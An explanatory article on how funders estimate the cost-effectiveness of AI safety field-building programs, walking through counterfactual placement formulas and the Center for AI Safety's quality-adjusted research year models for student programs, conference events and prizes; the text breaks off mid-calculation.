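# Estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety field-building programs

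## What these estimates measure

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working on it full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. Some joined because AI was in the news, and others came through field-building programs, which are activities such as courses, fellowships, prizes and conference events that aim to increase the number or quality of people working on AI safety. Several organizations have tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of these programs, usually as dollars per researcher or years of research per dollar.

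The programs have little in common beyond their aim. BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses of 25 to 40 hours, which participants work through in groups. According to its *About us* page, over 10,000 people have taken one. MATS is a research fellowship that matches fellows with mentors from places such as the AI company Anthropic or the nonprofit Redwood Research. Fellows in its winter 2027 cohort get a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, along with housing and food. Student groups are more modest. In a career story collected in Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), one person in the field remembered seven to ten Harvard students meeting weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, before the university had a formal AI safety group. He later directed that group and then joined OpenAI. Conference events include an alignment workshop that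 the nonprofit FAR.AI hosted in New Orleans in 2023, when NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, was meeting there.

All four kinds of program can apply to the same funder. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers training programs, events, groups and media under one heading, "capacity-building", and Bergal, who works on the team responsible, reports that it gave away over $150 million in 2025. Such a funder has to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on more fellows, more reading groups, or paying existing researchers. Costs per person differ widely. Stipend and computing alone come to $43,200 for each MATS fellow, while an online course needs neither. The effects per person presumably differ widely too. To compare the programs, the funder needs a common measure of their effects.

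### The basic formula

Bergal gives what she calls the naive case for field-building. A person can spend a little time on safety work, or use that time to get an equally talented friend to work on safety for life, which nearly doubles the person's lifetime contribution. She adds that the argument depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easily people can persuade others to join.

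There is another premise in the story, which is that the friend would never have come otherwise. Participants in real programs are mostly people who applied to an AI safety program, and some of them were on their way already. So the usual estimate starts from a difference between two chances:

Benefit = participants × (chance of doing safety research with the program − chance without it) × value per researcher

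or, in symbols,

B = N × (p₁ − p₀) × V

Cost-effectiveness is benefit divided by cost, B / C. The term p₀ stands for the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the program.

A hypothetical program has 50 participants and a budget of $1 million. A year or two later, the organizers find 30 of their alumni working in AI safety. The program's placement share is therefore 60%, which is the share of alumni who work in AI safety at follow-up, whatever the cause. But 20 of those 30, or 40% of all participants, would have entered the field anyway. The program produced 10 additional researchers, people who do AI safety research and would not have done so without it. It cost about $33,000 per alumnus working in AI safety, but $100,000 per additional researcher.

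Both divisions are correct arithmetic, and only the second has anything to do with what the funder bought. The trouble is that p₁ is fairly easy to find out and p₀ is not, and the answer depends heavily on p₀. Here is the same program, with the same 30 alumni in the field, under different assumptions about the counterfactual:

| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional researchers | Cost per additional researcher |
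|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $200,000 |
| 55% | 2.5 | $400,000 |

The five-percentage-point difference between the last two rows doubles the cost per additional researcher. Even if we could observe fifty identical people without the program, the share who entered the field would have a standard error of about seven points if the true share were 50%. The cost per additional researcher is therefore least certain for programs that mostly admit people who were already likely to enter, and these are also the programs whose placement shares look best. A program can even reduce the share of people who enter. 80,000 Hours warns that a poor introduction may put capable people off the field, though it thinks this is rare.

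Published placement shares need careful interpretation, even before considering what graduates would have done without the program. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". In an announcement for an earlier cohort, it reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025. Both figures at least specify which alumni they cover. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 talent programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), points out that BlueDot publishes this figure without defining an impactful role or giving the denominator or method.

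80,000 Hours has an estimate for the same organization, BlueDot Impact, that roughly follows the formula. BlueDot Impact had reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them held full-time AI safety roles. That is a placement share of roughly 14%, well below 25%, though "people reached" and "graduates" are not the same group and "AI safety roles" may be narrower than "impactful" ones. 80,000 Hours then assumes that the courses made each of those 1,000 people only around 10% more likely to join the field, and concludes that BlueDot Impact is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

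This estimate counts only one in ten of the 1,000 alumni now in the field, which is much more cautious than counting them all. Spread over all 7,000 participants, 100 careers means that the courses raised a person's chance of entering the field by about 1.4 percentage points on average, which seems plausible. But the 10% is an assumption, offered as a low one, and the total is proportional to it, so crediting the courses with 30% of those careers would give 300. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a note that the true figure is more complicated, because some alumni will take roles later, some will leave, and people outside BlueDot Impact's staff, such as those who lead the course discussions, also contributed.

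### Researchers and research years

Dollars per additional researcher is the simpler of the two common units. It sets V at 1 for everyone, so a person who stays in the field for eighteen months counts the same as one who stays for thirty years. The other unit, research years per dollar, replaces that 1 with the amount of work the person is likely to do, weighted by how good it is and when it happens. The best-developed version is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY) from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that modeled its own programs in 2023.

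The choice of unit can change which program ranks higher. Suppose the invented program's 10 additional researchers each stay in the field for five years, giving 50 research years for $1 million. A second program, also costing $1 million, produces only 5 additional researchers, but each stays for twelve years, giving 60 research years. The first program costs half as much per additional researcher ($100,000 against $200,000), but the second costs less per research year (about $16,700 against $20,000).

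A funder who thinks the next few years matter most will count later research for less. At a discount of 10% a year, five years of work counts as 4.1 and twelve years as 7.2, which puts the first program ahead again, 41 to 36. If the second program's recruits are undergraduates who will not start work for another six years, its total falls to 19. These comparisons differ only in how the funder values the alumni and, in the last one, when the second group starts.

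Research years are also a better measure for people who would have entered the field anyway, but later. If a fellowship brings someone into the field two years early, they count as an additional researcher in a survey after one year but not in a survey after three. Measured in research years, the fellowship adds about two years in both cases. Later sections call this effect a speed-up.

Each weight, however, is another number that someone has to estimate. Counting additional researchers requires one hard guess, which is how many people would have become researchers without the program. Counting quality-adjusted years requires that guess plus others about how long people stay, how able they are and whether their topic matters. Both units also leave out people who do something other than research. MATS now has tracks for policy and for founding new organizations, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate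 by two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 300 people will go through non-research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 2,000 in research fellowships. If V is the value of a researcher, those 300 people count for nothing in a cost-effectiveness estimate. A funder can widen the unit to include them, but then has to decide how many policy advisers are worth one researcher.

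### Average and marginal cost

The invented program spent $1 million on 50 people, so its average cost was $20,000 per participant. The marginal cost, the cost of one more participant, may be quite different. If $600,000 went on staff, selection and a building, and each participant added $8,000 in travel and living expenses, the fifty-first participant would cost $8,000.

A funder deciding whether the program should exist needs to compare its total cost with its total benefit. More often, the program already exists and its organizers want to expand it, so the relevant figures are the marginal cost and the marginal benefit. The fifty-first participant is the best of the people the organizers turned down, and there is no particular reason to think the program would help that person as much as the average member of the cohort. If it raises the person's chance of entering the field by the same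 20 points, an additional researcher costs $40,000. If it raises the chance by only 5 points, the cost is $160,000, even though the extra place seemed cheap.

People disagree about whether a program makes more difference through its marginal participants or its strongest ones. In the discussion under her audit, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest applicants are the most likely to find a safety job on their own, so a program may make the most difference among the people it only just admits. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, argued that a bootcamp of fifteen is really for its best three participants, who often go on to have more impact than the other twelve combined. The commenter said the others are there partly because nobody can tell in advance who the best three will be. The two claims are compatible, because the first is mostly about p₁ − p₀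 and the second about V, and a marginal participant could have a high p₁ − p₀ and a low V. Nobody has published data that would settle whether the product of the two is higher for marginal participants or for the strongest ones.

The marginal cost also stays at $8,000 only until the building is full. A research fellowship may be limited by its supply of good mentors, which money does not readily increase. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote in the same discussion that its mentors are unpaid volunteers and that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows. A fellowship that has run out of good mentors can still admit more people at a modest cost per head, but the extra fellows will get less out of it.

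### Where the method and the numbers come from

The quality-adjusted year comes from health economics, where a quality-adjusted life year is one year of life in full health. A treatment that gives a patient four more years at half of full health yields two quality-adjusted life years, and a health service can divide cost by that total to compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug. Research years are calculated the same way, but they count years of research instead of life and are weighted by ability or topic instead of health. Health economists can often estimate a treatment's effect from trials in which a similar group of patients went without it, whereas Thomas-Walters found that none of her 17 programs had published any comparison group.

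The other precursor to these estimates is the count of career changes. Organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, were counting the career changes they influenced well before AI safety programs had budgets worth analyzing. For years, 80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes", cases in which people reported that its advice had changed their career plans, and it later weighted these changes by how much good it expected from them. Counting additional researchers is a similar method and has the same problem, because the person who reports a change also has to guess what would have happened without the advice or program.

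The evidence is stronger for N and C than for p₁ and p₀. N and C are in a program's own accounts, so anyone with access can do the budget arithmetic, although only one of the 17 programs had published a full cost per outcome when Thomas-Walters checked. Alumni surveys and public career profiles provide p₁. No record exists for p₀, so people have estimated it in different ways. The Center for AI Safety based its models on elicited guesses, and MATS asked its alumni. Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 participants in that part-time research program, identified those who did more safety research afterwards, and judged whether they would have succeeded without the camp. A comparison group of applicants who narrowly missed admission would give a better estimate, and Thomas-Walters wants the programs to run that study.

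V shrinks if the new researcher takes a post that another capable person would have filled (displacement). Estimating V also requires a rule for dividing credit among programs when the same person went through a student group, a course and a fellowship. Such overlaps are common. One person in Bergal's collection joined a reading group at Harvard, met a researcher from Redwood at the group's retreat, did MATS at Redwood and now works there.

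When funders lack data for the formula, they rely on judgment, informed by surveys of what people say influenced them. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of people working, or likely to work, on global catastrophic risks, 60% of respondents named a program that Bergal's team was funding among their four most important influences. This is decent evidence that the programs matter to people who stay in the field, but it doesn't provide a value for p₀, and the survey misses people who took a course and then did something else. Bergal moved from technical grantmaking to capacity-building because she thought capacity-building was several times more impactful, perhaps ten times, though she writes that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two.

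## How the Center for AI Safety models student programs

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace that kind of judgment with an explicit model. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, which it published in July 2023, estimates how many QARYs four student programs produce per million dollars and compares the programs with the simpler option of paying a researcher. A companion analysis applied the same model to conference events and prizes.

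The Atlas Fellowship was a 10-day in-person program, with a scholarship attached, that taught high school students rationality and some AI safety. MLSS was the center's own summer course in machine-learning safety for undergraduates, which it had already dropped in favor of a successor it expected to be more cost-effective. The undergraduate stipends came from the ML Safety Student Scholarship, which paid students who had a research opportunity in the field. The student group is a composite, representing an expensive and demanding group at a top university, similar to real ones at Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The center modeled all four programs as if they had not happened yet, so the costs and attendance are expected values, though recent versions of the programs informed many of them.

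### The quality-adjusted research year

One QARY is a year of work, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning research community. The topic is as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now rather than later, and stays in AI. Hardly anyone fits this description exactly, so the modelers weight each person's work by seven factors:

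- Research labor is the time spent on research, where 1 means full time.
- Scientist-equivalence is the rate at which the modelers would trade an hour from this type of researcher for an hour of otherwise similar work by a research scientist.
- Ability is the same kind of rate, between this researcher and one of average ability.
- Relevance is the rate between this topic and adversarial robustness.
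- Productivity is the researcher's output relative to their own career peak.
- Time discount is the value of work at that date relative to work now.
- The last factor is the chance that the person is still working in AI.

The model multiplies the seven together at each moment and adds up the result over 60 years from the start of the program:

QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labor × scientist-equivalence × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

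Scientist-equivalence and ability stay constant over time in the model, so they can also be moved outside the integral. The other factors are multiplied together too, so a tenfold error in any factor that applies throughout a career causes a tenfold error in the estimate.

Some of the factors are empirical estimates and others are value judgments. Following alumni for a few decades could test the estimated chance of staying in AI, but it couldn't test relevance, which reflects the trade-offs the modelers would accept. Two people who agreed on every fact about a program's alumni could therefore still disagree about how many QARYs it had produced.

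The program's benefit is the difference between two runs of this calculation, one with the program and one without it. If Q₁ and Q₀ are the QARYs per participant in the two cases, then

B = N × (Q₁ − Q₀)

According to *Parameters*, the guide to the model's code, every set of inputs has a counterpart for the world in which the program never happens, and any input can differ between the two. A program can therefore change what someone works on, as well as their chance of becoming a safety researcher, which was all it could change in the previous section's basic formula. A student who would have become a machine-learning researcher anyway still adds to the benefit if the program moves them to a topic that the center considers more relevant.

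### A worked example

The center starts with a hypothetical program that has a budget of $200,000 and supports 10 undergraduates. Each will graduate in two years and has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, for a scientist-equivalence of 0.02. The center assumes that the students are of average ability, always work at peak productivity, and never leave AI during their 58-year careers, which run from year 2 to year 60. For now, it applies no time discount.

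With the program, they work on adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1. Without it, they have exactly the same careers but work on something with a relevance of 0. So each participant's expected QARYs are

with the program: 0.02 × 1 × 58 = 1.16

without the program: 0.02 × 0 × 58 = 0

Ten participants produce 10 × (1.16 − 0) = 11.6 QARYs. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.

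If a program costs $200,000 and each of its ten students has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist because of it, the program produces an expected 0.2 additional scientists, at a cost of $1 million per scientist. A scientist who works for 58 years at a weight of 1 produces 58 QARYs, so this is equivalent to 58 QARYs per $1 million.

### Cost and number of participants

The modelers moved from the imaginary program to the real ones by replacing its assumptions in four stages. First, they kept 1.16 QARYs per participant and changed only the budget and the number of people it supports. They split each budget into fixed costs, such as buying property or devising the program, and variable costs, such as stipends and advertising, which grow with the number of participants.

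Since every participant counts for 1.16 QARYs at this stage, dividing each program's total by 1.16 gives the approximate number of participants, and from that the cost of each:

| Program | Budget | Fixed costs | Participants (approx.) | Total cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | $1,900 | 24 | $2,100 |
| Student group | $350,000 | $68,000 | 155 | $2,300 |
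| MLSS | $330,000 | $4,800 | 55 | $6,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | $1,360,000 | 110 | $80,000 |

The code guide gives the variable cost of an MLSS student as ($10,000 + 7 × $4,500) / 7, or about $5,900. At that cost, the variable budget of $325,000 would pay for 55 students, which matches the table. The student group's row is less certain because some members are PhD students and because the group, unlike the other three programs, cannot know how many people a given budget will attract. The modelers also counted only students who are new to the group that year, about a third of those they would expect to participate meaningfully.

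Here is what happens to the four programs as the modelers add the remaining factors. All figures are QARYs per $1 million.

| Stage | Stipends | Student group | MLSS | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 560 | 520 | 190 | 15 |
| Adding career paths and scientist-equivalence | 2,600 | 470 | 270 | 39 |
| Adding ability and relevance | 18,000 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 340 |
| Adding productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 340 | 140 | 19 | 4.7 |

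The numbers vary by a factor of fifty or more, but the order of the four programs is the same in every row. In the first row, the programs differ only in cost per participant, so dividing each program's budget by its headcount would give the same ranking. The rest of the model affects how far apart the programs are and whether any of them is more cost-effective than paying a researcher directly.

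### Career paths and scientist-equivalence

The second stage replaces the flat 2% chance with a career path for each program. A participant first has to pursue technical safety work seriously, such as by getting a relevant research internship. Some then enter a top PhD program, and some find a position at a leading research institution, with or without a PhD. The modelers multiply the chances along each route and weight the job it leads to at 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student.

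For someone with a PhD, the weighted average over the possible jobs comes to about 0.67:

chance of scientist × 1 + chance of professor × 10 + chance of engineer × 0.1 ≈ 0.67

The professor's weight can account for most of this sum. For example, hypothetical chances of 5% for professor, 16% for scientist and 10% for engineer give a total of 0.67, and three quarters of that comes from the 5% who become professors. The average student's weight rises from 0.1 during the PhD to 0.67 after finishing it, so most of a PhD student's value comes from what they might do afterwards.

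In the comments under the analysis, oliver z defended the tenfold gap between a scientist and a PhD student by arguing that few PhD students become scientists and that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations. Both claims seem right, but citations accumulate over a career, while scientist-equivalence is supposed to compare one hour of work with another. A scientist with ten times a student's citations may have been publishing for much longer. The engineer's weight deserves at least as much scrutiny, because it implies that a program that produces ten research engineers does no more good than one that produces a single scientist of the same ability on the same topic.

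The effect of this stage varies a lot between programs. The stipends gain most, rising from 560 to 2,600 (from 1.16 to about 5.4 QARYs per participant). Atlas rises from 15 to 39 and MLSS from 190 to 270, while the student group falls from 520 to 470. The analysis attributes these changes to how much each program raises its participants' expected scientist-equivalence above what it would have been otherwise. That makes some sense for the stipends, since a research placement is already an early step toward a research career.

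### Ability and relevance

The modelers assume that each student added as a program expands is slightly less able than the last, so average ability also falls, but more slowly. The model explicitly includes this part of the difference between average and marginal benefit.

At the program sizes the center considered, mean ability is about 1.1 for Atlas, 1 for the stipend program and the student group's undergraduates, 0.9 for MLSS, and 1.5 for the student group's PhD students. Size cannot be the only influence on these averages, since Atlas admits more than four times as many people as the stipend program and still has a higher average. The modelers evidently think Atlas draws on a stronger pool.

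The modelers deliberately kept these values close together. "Ability" means the research ability they expect of a participant if that participant becomes a researcher. Once publication records exist, they think it might be reasonable to say that researchers differ in ability by several orders of magnitude, but they do not think anyone could be nearly as confident about students in advance.

So ability cannot explain much of the third row of the table, in which Atlas gains almost ninefold, the stipends about sevenfold, the student group sixfold and MLSS less than fourfold. Most of the gain comes from relevance, because the relevance weights have a much wider range than the ability weights. Research on trojans, hidden behaviors planted in a model, gets a weight of 10, and topics that the center thinks have little to do with safety get 0. A program that moves a student from one of those topics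 to trojans can add far more than one that finds a student who is 10% more able.

MLSS does badly at this point because the modelers think it changed its students' topics relatively little. They assume that MLSS and student-group participants would have done equally relevant work without the programs, so the difference between the two comes from how much they expect each program to change that relevance. They also expect some students who work on highly relevant topics during a PhD to move to less relevant ones afterward, which reduces the benefit from then on.

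One reader asked whether Atlas gains so much here because the modelers thought its alumni would otherwise have done no useful AI work. The comments contain no answer. That assumption would be reasonable for high school students, most of whom have no research plans, but it raises the familiar problem of estimating what participants would have done without the program. In this model, that estimate is hard to see because it is part of the relevance weight.

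### Productivity, staying in AI and the time discount

The last stage removes most of the value that the earlier stages add. It accounts for people being less productive early in their careers than at their peak, and for some of them leaving AI. The largest reduction comes from discounting research by 20% for each year until it is done, so work done t years from now has a weight of 0.8ᵗ.

This is a steep discount. Someone who began research today and never retired would contribute less than 4.5 discounted years in total. Applied to the imaginary program with ten undergraduates, the discount turns each 58-year career, starting in two years, into

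∫₂⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 2.9

years. The program's 11.6 QARYs become 0.57, and its cost-effectiveness falls from 58 to 2.9 per $1 million. If the students first did PhDs and started work in year 8, each career would count for only 0.75 years. Every three years of delay cuts the value roughly in half.

The estimates for the four programs fall by different amounts, mainly because their participants start research at different times. The estimates for MLSS and the stipends, which are both for undergraduates, each fall by a factor of about 50. The student group's estimate falls by a factor of only about 20 because the group includes PhD students who will be doing research soon. Atlas has the youngest participants, and its estimate falls by a factor of about 70.

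Atlas loses less than its participants' age would suggest. Its extra loss relative to the two undergraduate programs is what a further delay of about a year and a half would cause, but high school students are usually further behind undergraduates than that. The loss is probably smaller because the modelers gave Atlas participants much better prospects on the path without a PhD, which leads to research sooner. If Atlas had lost only as much as MLSS at this stage, it would have finished at about 6.4 instead of 4.7, and would still have been last.

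### Why the programs end where they do

The programs compare rather differently per participant than in the headline results. Dividing each program's final benefit by its approximate number of participants gives about 0.7 QARYs per stipend recipient, 0.4 per Atlas participant, 0.3 per student group member, and 0.12 per MLSS student. Atlas therefore produces about three times as much benefit per person as MLSS, and slightly more than the student group.

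Atlas was much less cost-effective than the student group because it cost $80,000 per participant, about 35 times as much. To match the group's 140 QARYs per $1 million, it would have had to produce its 43 QARYs for about $300,000 instead of $9 million. The modelers acknowledge that they may have been a little unfair to Atlas, because it was about to cut its participant stipends and they used the older costs. But they also say that they leaned toward optimism to compensate for its organizers being too busy to discuss the inputs. The thirtyfold gap seems too large for either adjustment to close.

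The student group scores well for the opposite reason. Its effect on the average member is unremarkable, but it reaches many people at low cost, and some of them are PhD students, who are more able on average and closer to doing research. MLSS cost almost three times as much per participant as the student group and had the smallest effect on each one. The stipends do well on nearly everything. They are cheap, they improve recipients' career prospects more than the other programs do, and they move recipients toward more relevant topics.

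The stipend program had a budget of $50,000 and about 24 participants, so its figure of 340 QARYs per $1 million does not mean that the next $1 million would produce 340 QARYs. Another $1 million would pay for nearly 500 students, and the model implies that their mean ability would be lower. They would also need as many suitable undergraduate research placements, each with a willing supervisor.

### Comparison with funding researchers directly

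Instead of training students, a funder can pay existing researchers to change topics, and the center modeled two such grants for comparison. One pays a research scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year, and the other pays a PhD student $250,000 to do so for five years. In the model, both would otherwise have worked on something with a relevance of 0. The table below compares these grants with the four programs. Its last column shows how much a funder would have to spend on the scientist, at the same rate, to get the same number of QARYs.

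| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million | Cost of the same QARYs from the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $100,000 |
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $500,000 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $300,000 |
| PhD student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 | $52,000 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 | $38,000 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 | $260,000 |

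*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* concludes that student groups and stipends "compare favorably" with these baselines. The stipends beat both. The student group scores well above the PhD student and slightly below the scientist (140 versus 170), but that second difference is far too small to be meaningful in a model of this kind.

It may seem odd that a scientist can do 84 years of research in one year. A reader said so in the comments, and the answer is that both baselines assume a researcher of ten times average ability on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. For the scientist, whose scientist-equivalence is 1, the calculation begins with

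1 year × 1 × 10 × 10 = 100

The modeling team replied that the time discount and productivity reduce this to 84. The average discount over the first year is about 0.90, so the remaining factors must multiply to about 0.94. This fits the team's remark that the scientist is very slightly below peak productivity.

The PhD student works for five times as long but has a scientist-equivalence of 0.1, so the starting point is

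5 years × 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 50

The reply multiplied this by about 0.5 for productivity, since students midway through a PhD are half as productive as at their peak, and by another 0.5 for the time discount. That gives 12.5, and the reply attributed the remaining gap to rounding. But the average discount over five years at 20% is 0.6, not 0.5, which raises the estimate to 15 and widens the gap. To get 8.7, productivity and any other factors would have to average about 0.29. Very low productivity early in the PhD could explain some of that, and oliver z mentioned that students improve a great deal over the five years. The published explanation reproduces the scientist's figure quite well, but the PhD student's only roughly.

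oliver z also confirmed the two factors of ten. Another reader then went looking for the tenfold ability in the published code and could not find it. In every parameter file the ability variables were set to 1, and when the reader had the code print the average ability in each model, that also seemed to be 1. "Where is the 10x coming from?" the reader asked. Nobody replied in the thread.

The figure of 84 must include a factor of about 100 from somewhere, because one year of an average scientist's work on adversarial robustness cannot be worth more than 1 QARY. Perhaps the modelers entered the tenfold ability through a different input, or the published files are not the ones used to produce the published results. The reader's observation is also hard to reconcile with the students' mean abilities, which are supposed to range from 0.9 to 1.5. This could change the students' results by half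 at most. It matters much more for the baselines, since a scientist of average ability would produce about 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million, and even MLSS would appear slightly more cost-effective than that.

A funder may not be able to find a scientist with ten times the average ability. The modelers describe the assumption as similar to supposing that the grant "reliably selects unusually productive researchers". That is easier with scientists than with students, because scientists have publication records, but such a scientist has probably attracted other funders too. The assumption therefore makes the student programs look worse relative to direct funding than they otherwise would.

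Another assumption works strongly the other way. The benefits of the baseline grants stop when the money does. The student programs, in contrast, can influence their participants' research for up to 60 years. If the funded PhD student carried on with trojans research after graduating, the model's own weights would give

0.67 × 10 × 10 × ∫₅⁶⁰ 0.8ᵗ dt ≈ 98

further QARYs, before any deduction for productivity or for leaving the field. Compared with the 8.7 QARYs from the PhD itself, this is enormous. Even a 10% chance that the grant changed the student's topic for good could come close to doubling the value of the grant. It seems inconsistent to assume that a summer course can have a lasting effect on what someone studies and that five years of paid research cannot.

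Each of the two assumptions can change a baseline by a factor of about ten, and they do not neatly cancel out. The stipends score only twice as high as the scientist, so the model gives little reason to prefer either stipends or direct funding. It gives a stronger reason to doubt that Atlas was a cheap way of producing technical research. Atlas scores about 36 times lower than the scientist and 7 times lower than the PhD student, and it would still score lower than an average scientist.

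### What the unit leaves out

The list of weighted jobs contains only scientists, professors, engineers and PhD students, so policy work counts for nothing, as in other research-based units. An alumnus who starts a student group at another university also earns the program no QARYs, which is strange for a model of field-building. The formula has no term for persuading other people to join, and Bergal's naive case depends on that effect.

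The center calls its models reductionist and lists some effects that they ignore. One is interaction between programs. A stipend is presumably more useful to a student who has already learned which research problems matter, perhaps in a student group, and the group is more useful if its members can get stipends afterwards. Because the center evaluated the two separately, its estimates don't show what a funder would get by supporting both. The models also ignore threshold effects. A student group with two organizers might collapse when one graduates, while a group with five might last for years, in which case funding the third organizer would be worth far more than funding the average one. Finally, the models omit diffuse effects, such as a general change in how machine-learning students talk about safety, which would be difficult to attribute to any one participant. Partly for these reasons,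 the center says that a program with a low score may still be worth having in a wider portfolio.

These omissions affect some programs more than others. The stipends were meant to get undergraduates into safety research, so QARYs measure most of their intended benefit. Atlas was a rationality program with some AI safety content. The model excludes any benefit from its alumni reasoning better and doing valuable work in other fields, or from the scholarships helping the students who received them, but still attributes the full $9 million cost to AI safety research. The analysis states this limitation in its opening summary, though people can easily quote the 4.7 figure without it.

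Atlas would score higher if only part of its cost were charged to AI safety research, assuming its other aims justified the rest. With a third of the cost charged this way, it would score about 14, still below MLSS. With a tenth, it would score 47, above the PhD student but well below the student group. It would match the student group only if about 3% of its cost were charged to safety research.

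## Conference events, prizes and the assumptions that drive the results

Students need years to become researchers, and the 20% discount removes much of their value while they train, whereas professionals are already doing research. In *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), the Center for AI Safety applied its model to three programs for professionals, and all three scored higher than any of the student programs.

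The Trojan Detection Challenge offered prizes for trojans research at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. At the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop, researchers submitted papers, gave presentations and competed for awards, some of which went to papers with an appendix on existential risk. The NeurIPS ML Safety Social was a social event at the same conference. The center also modeled two hypothetical variants. One is a prize like the Trojan challenge, but for research on power aversion (making AI systems less inclined to seek power) and with $15,000 less in awards. The other is the workshop with $75,000 less in awards.

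| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that the social did more for safety research than the $500,000 grant to a scientist, which produces 84 QARYs and would use up $5,200 in about four days.

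### Cost per participant

The modelers again start with an imaginary program. It spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom has a 1% chance of moving from a topic with a relevance of 0 to adversarial robustness and staying there for 60 years. Each participant produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs, so the program produces 60, or 600 per $1 million. The modelers then substitute the real costs and attendance, and then apply the same factors as for students. All figures are QARYs per $1 million.

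| Stage | Social | Workshop | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Adding career paths and scientist-equivalence | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
| Adding ability and relevance | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Adding productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

In the last row, the social is about 74 times as cost-effective as the challenge. Most of this gap comes from cost per participant, the only difference between the programs in the first row. It was about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the challenge, which makes the social 19 times as cost-effective as the challenge. The mix of researchers multiplies that ratio by six, because many professors came to the social and many engineers entered the challenge. The relevance step then reduces the ratio by about a third, and the last step hardly changes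 it. Ability has no effect because the modelers gave every professional an ability of 1, reasoning that the programs are not selective, so a larger one need not attract weaker people.

The average person at the social counts as about 2.2 scientists. The center gives a professor a weight of 10 and anyone else a weight of at most 1, so between 13% and 21% of the guests must have been professors. Those professors would account for at least 60% of the social's total weight. The social's estimated value would be considerably lower if an hour of a professor's research were worth two or three hours of a scientist's instead of ten.

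Cost also explains why the social does so much better than direct funding. A scientist's grant costs about 33,000 times as much as one guest. The center assumes that the scientist has ten times the ability and that the grant changes the relevance of their work at least 100 times as much as any of the three programs does, but these advantages together don't offset the difference in cost.

The social could be run on a $5,200 budget because its guests were already at NeurIPS. The budget covered the organizers' time and the event itself, but not the 300 guests' flights and registration fees. The center also defined guests generously, counting roughly everyone who stayed for more than five minutes.

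### Why the social cannot scale

At $15 each, $1 million would pay for about 67,000 guests. NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) lists 9,835 in-person registrations for the 2022 conference. If all of those people had attended the social and responded like the average guest, the total would have been about 4,800 QARYs, far below 29,000. The real limit is presumably much lower, because the people most open to a safety event are likely to come to the first one.

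The model includes diminishing returns of this kind, with attendance growing more slowly as the variable budget grows. The modelers calibrated the curve to practitioners' estimates of attendance at the actual budget and relied on intuition for other budgets, and they recommend "healthy skepticism" about the results. They conclude that someone with a large budget and only these programs to choose from should probably run several at once. That seems right, and it makes the social's score less important in practice, because a funder with $1 million can pay for the social and still have $995,000 left to allocate.

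Larger prize budgets produce more benefit, but with diminishing returns. Awards account for $100,000 of the workshop's $110,000 budget. Cutting the awards by $75,000, as in the hypothetical cheaper version, lowers the benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. The first $35,000 of the budget produces about 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, while the remaining $75,000 produces 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million. The published figure of 3,300 is the average over the full budget. By the model's figures, the organizers could have run the smaller workshop and spent the other $75,000 on something more cost-effective, such as the power aversion prize.

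### Small changes in what people study

Professionals already have research careers, so these programs can add QARYs only by changing what people work on. The modelers assume these changes are very small.

In the Trojan challenge, they suppose that scientists, professors and PhD students each had a 50% chance of working on trojans beforehand, with a relevance of 10, and a 50% chance of working on something with a relevance of 0.1. The average is

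0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

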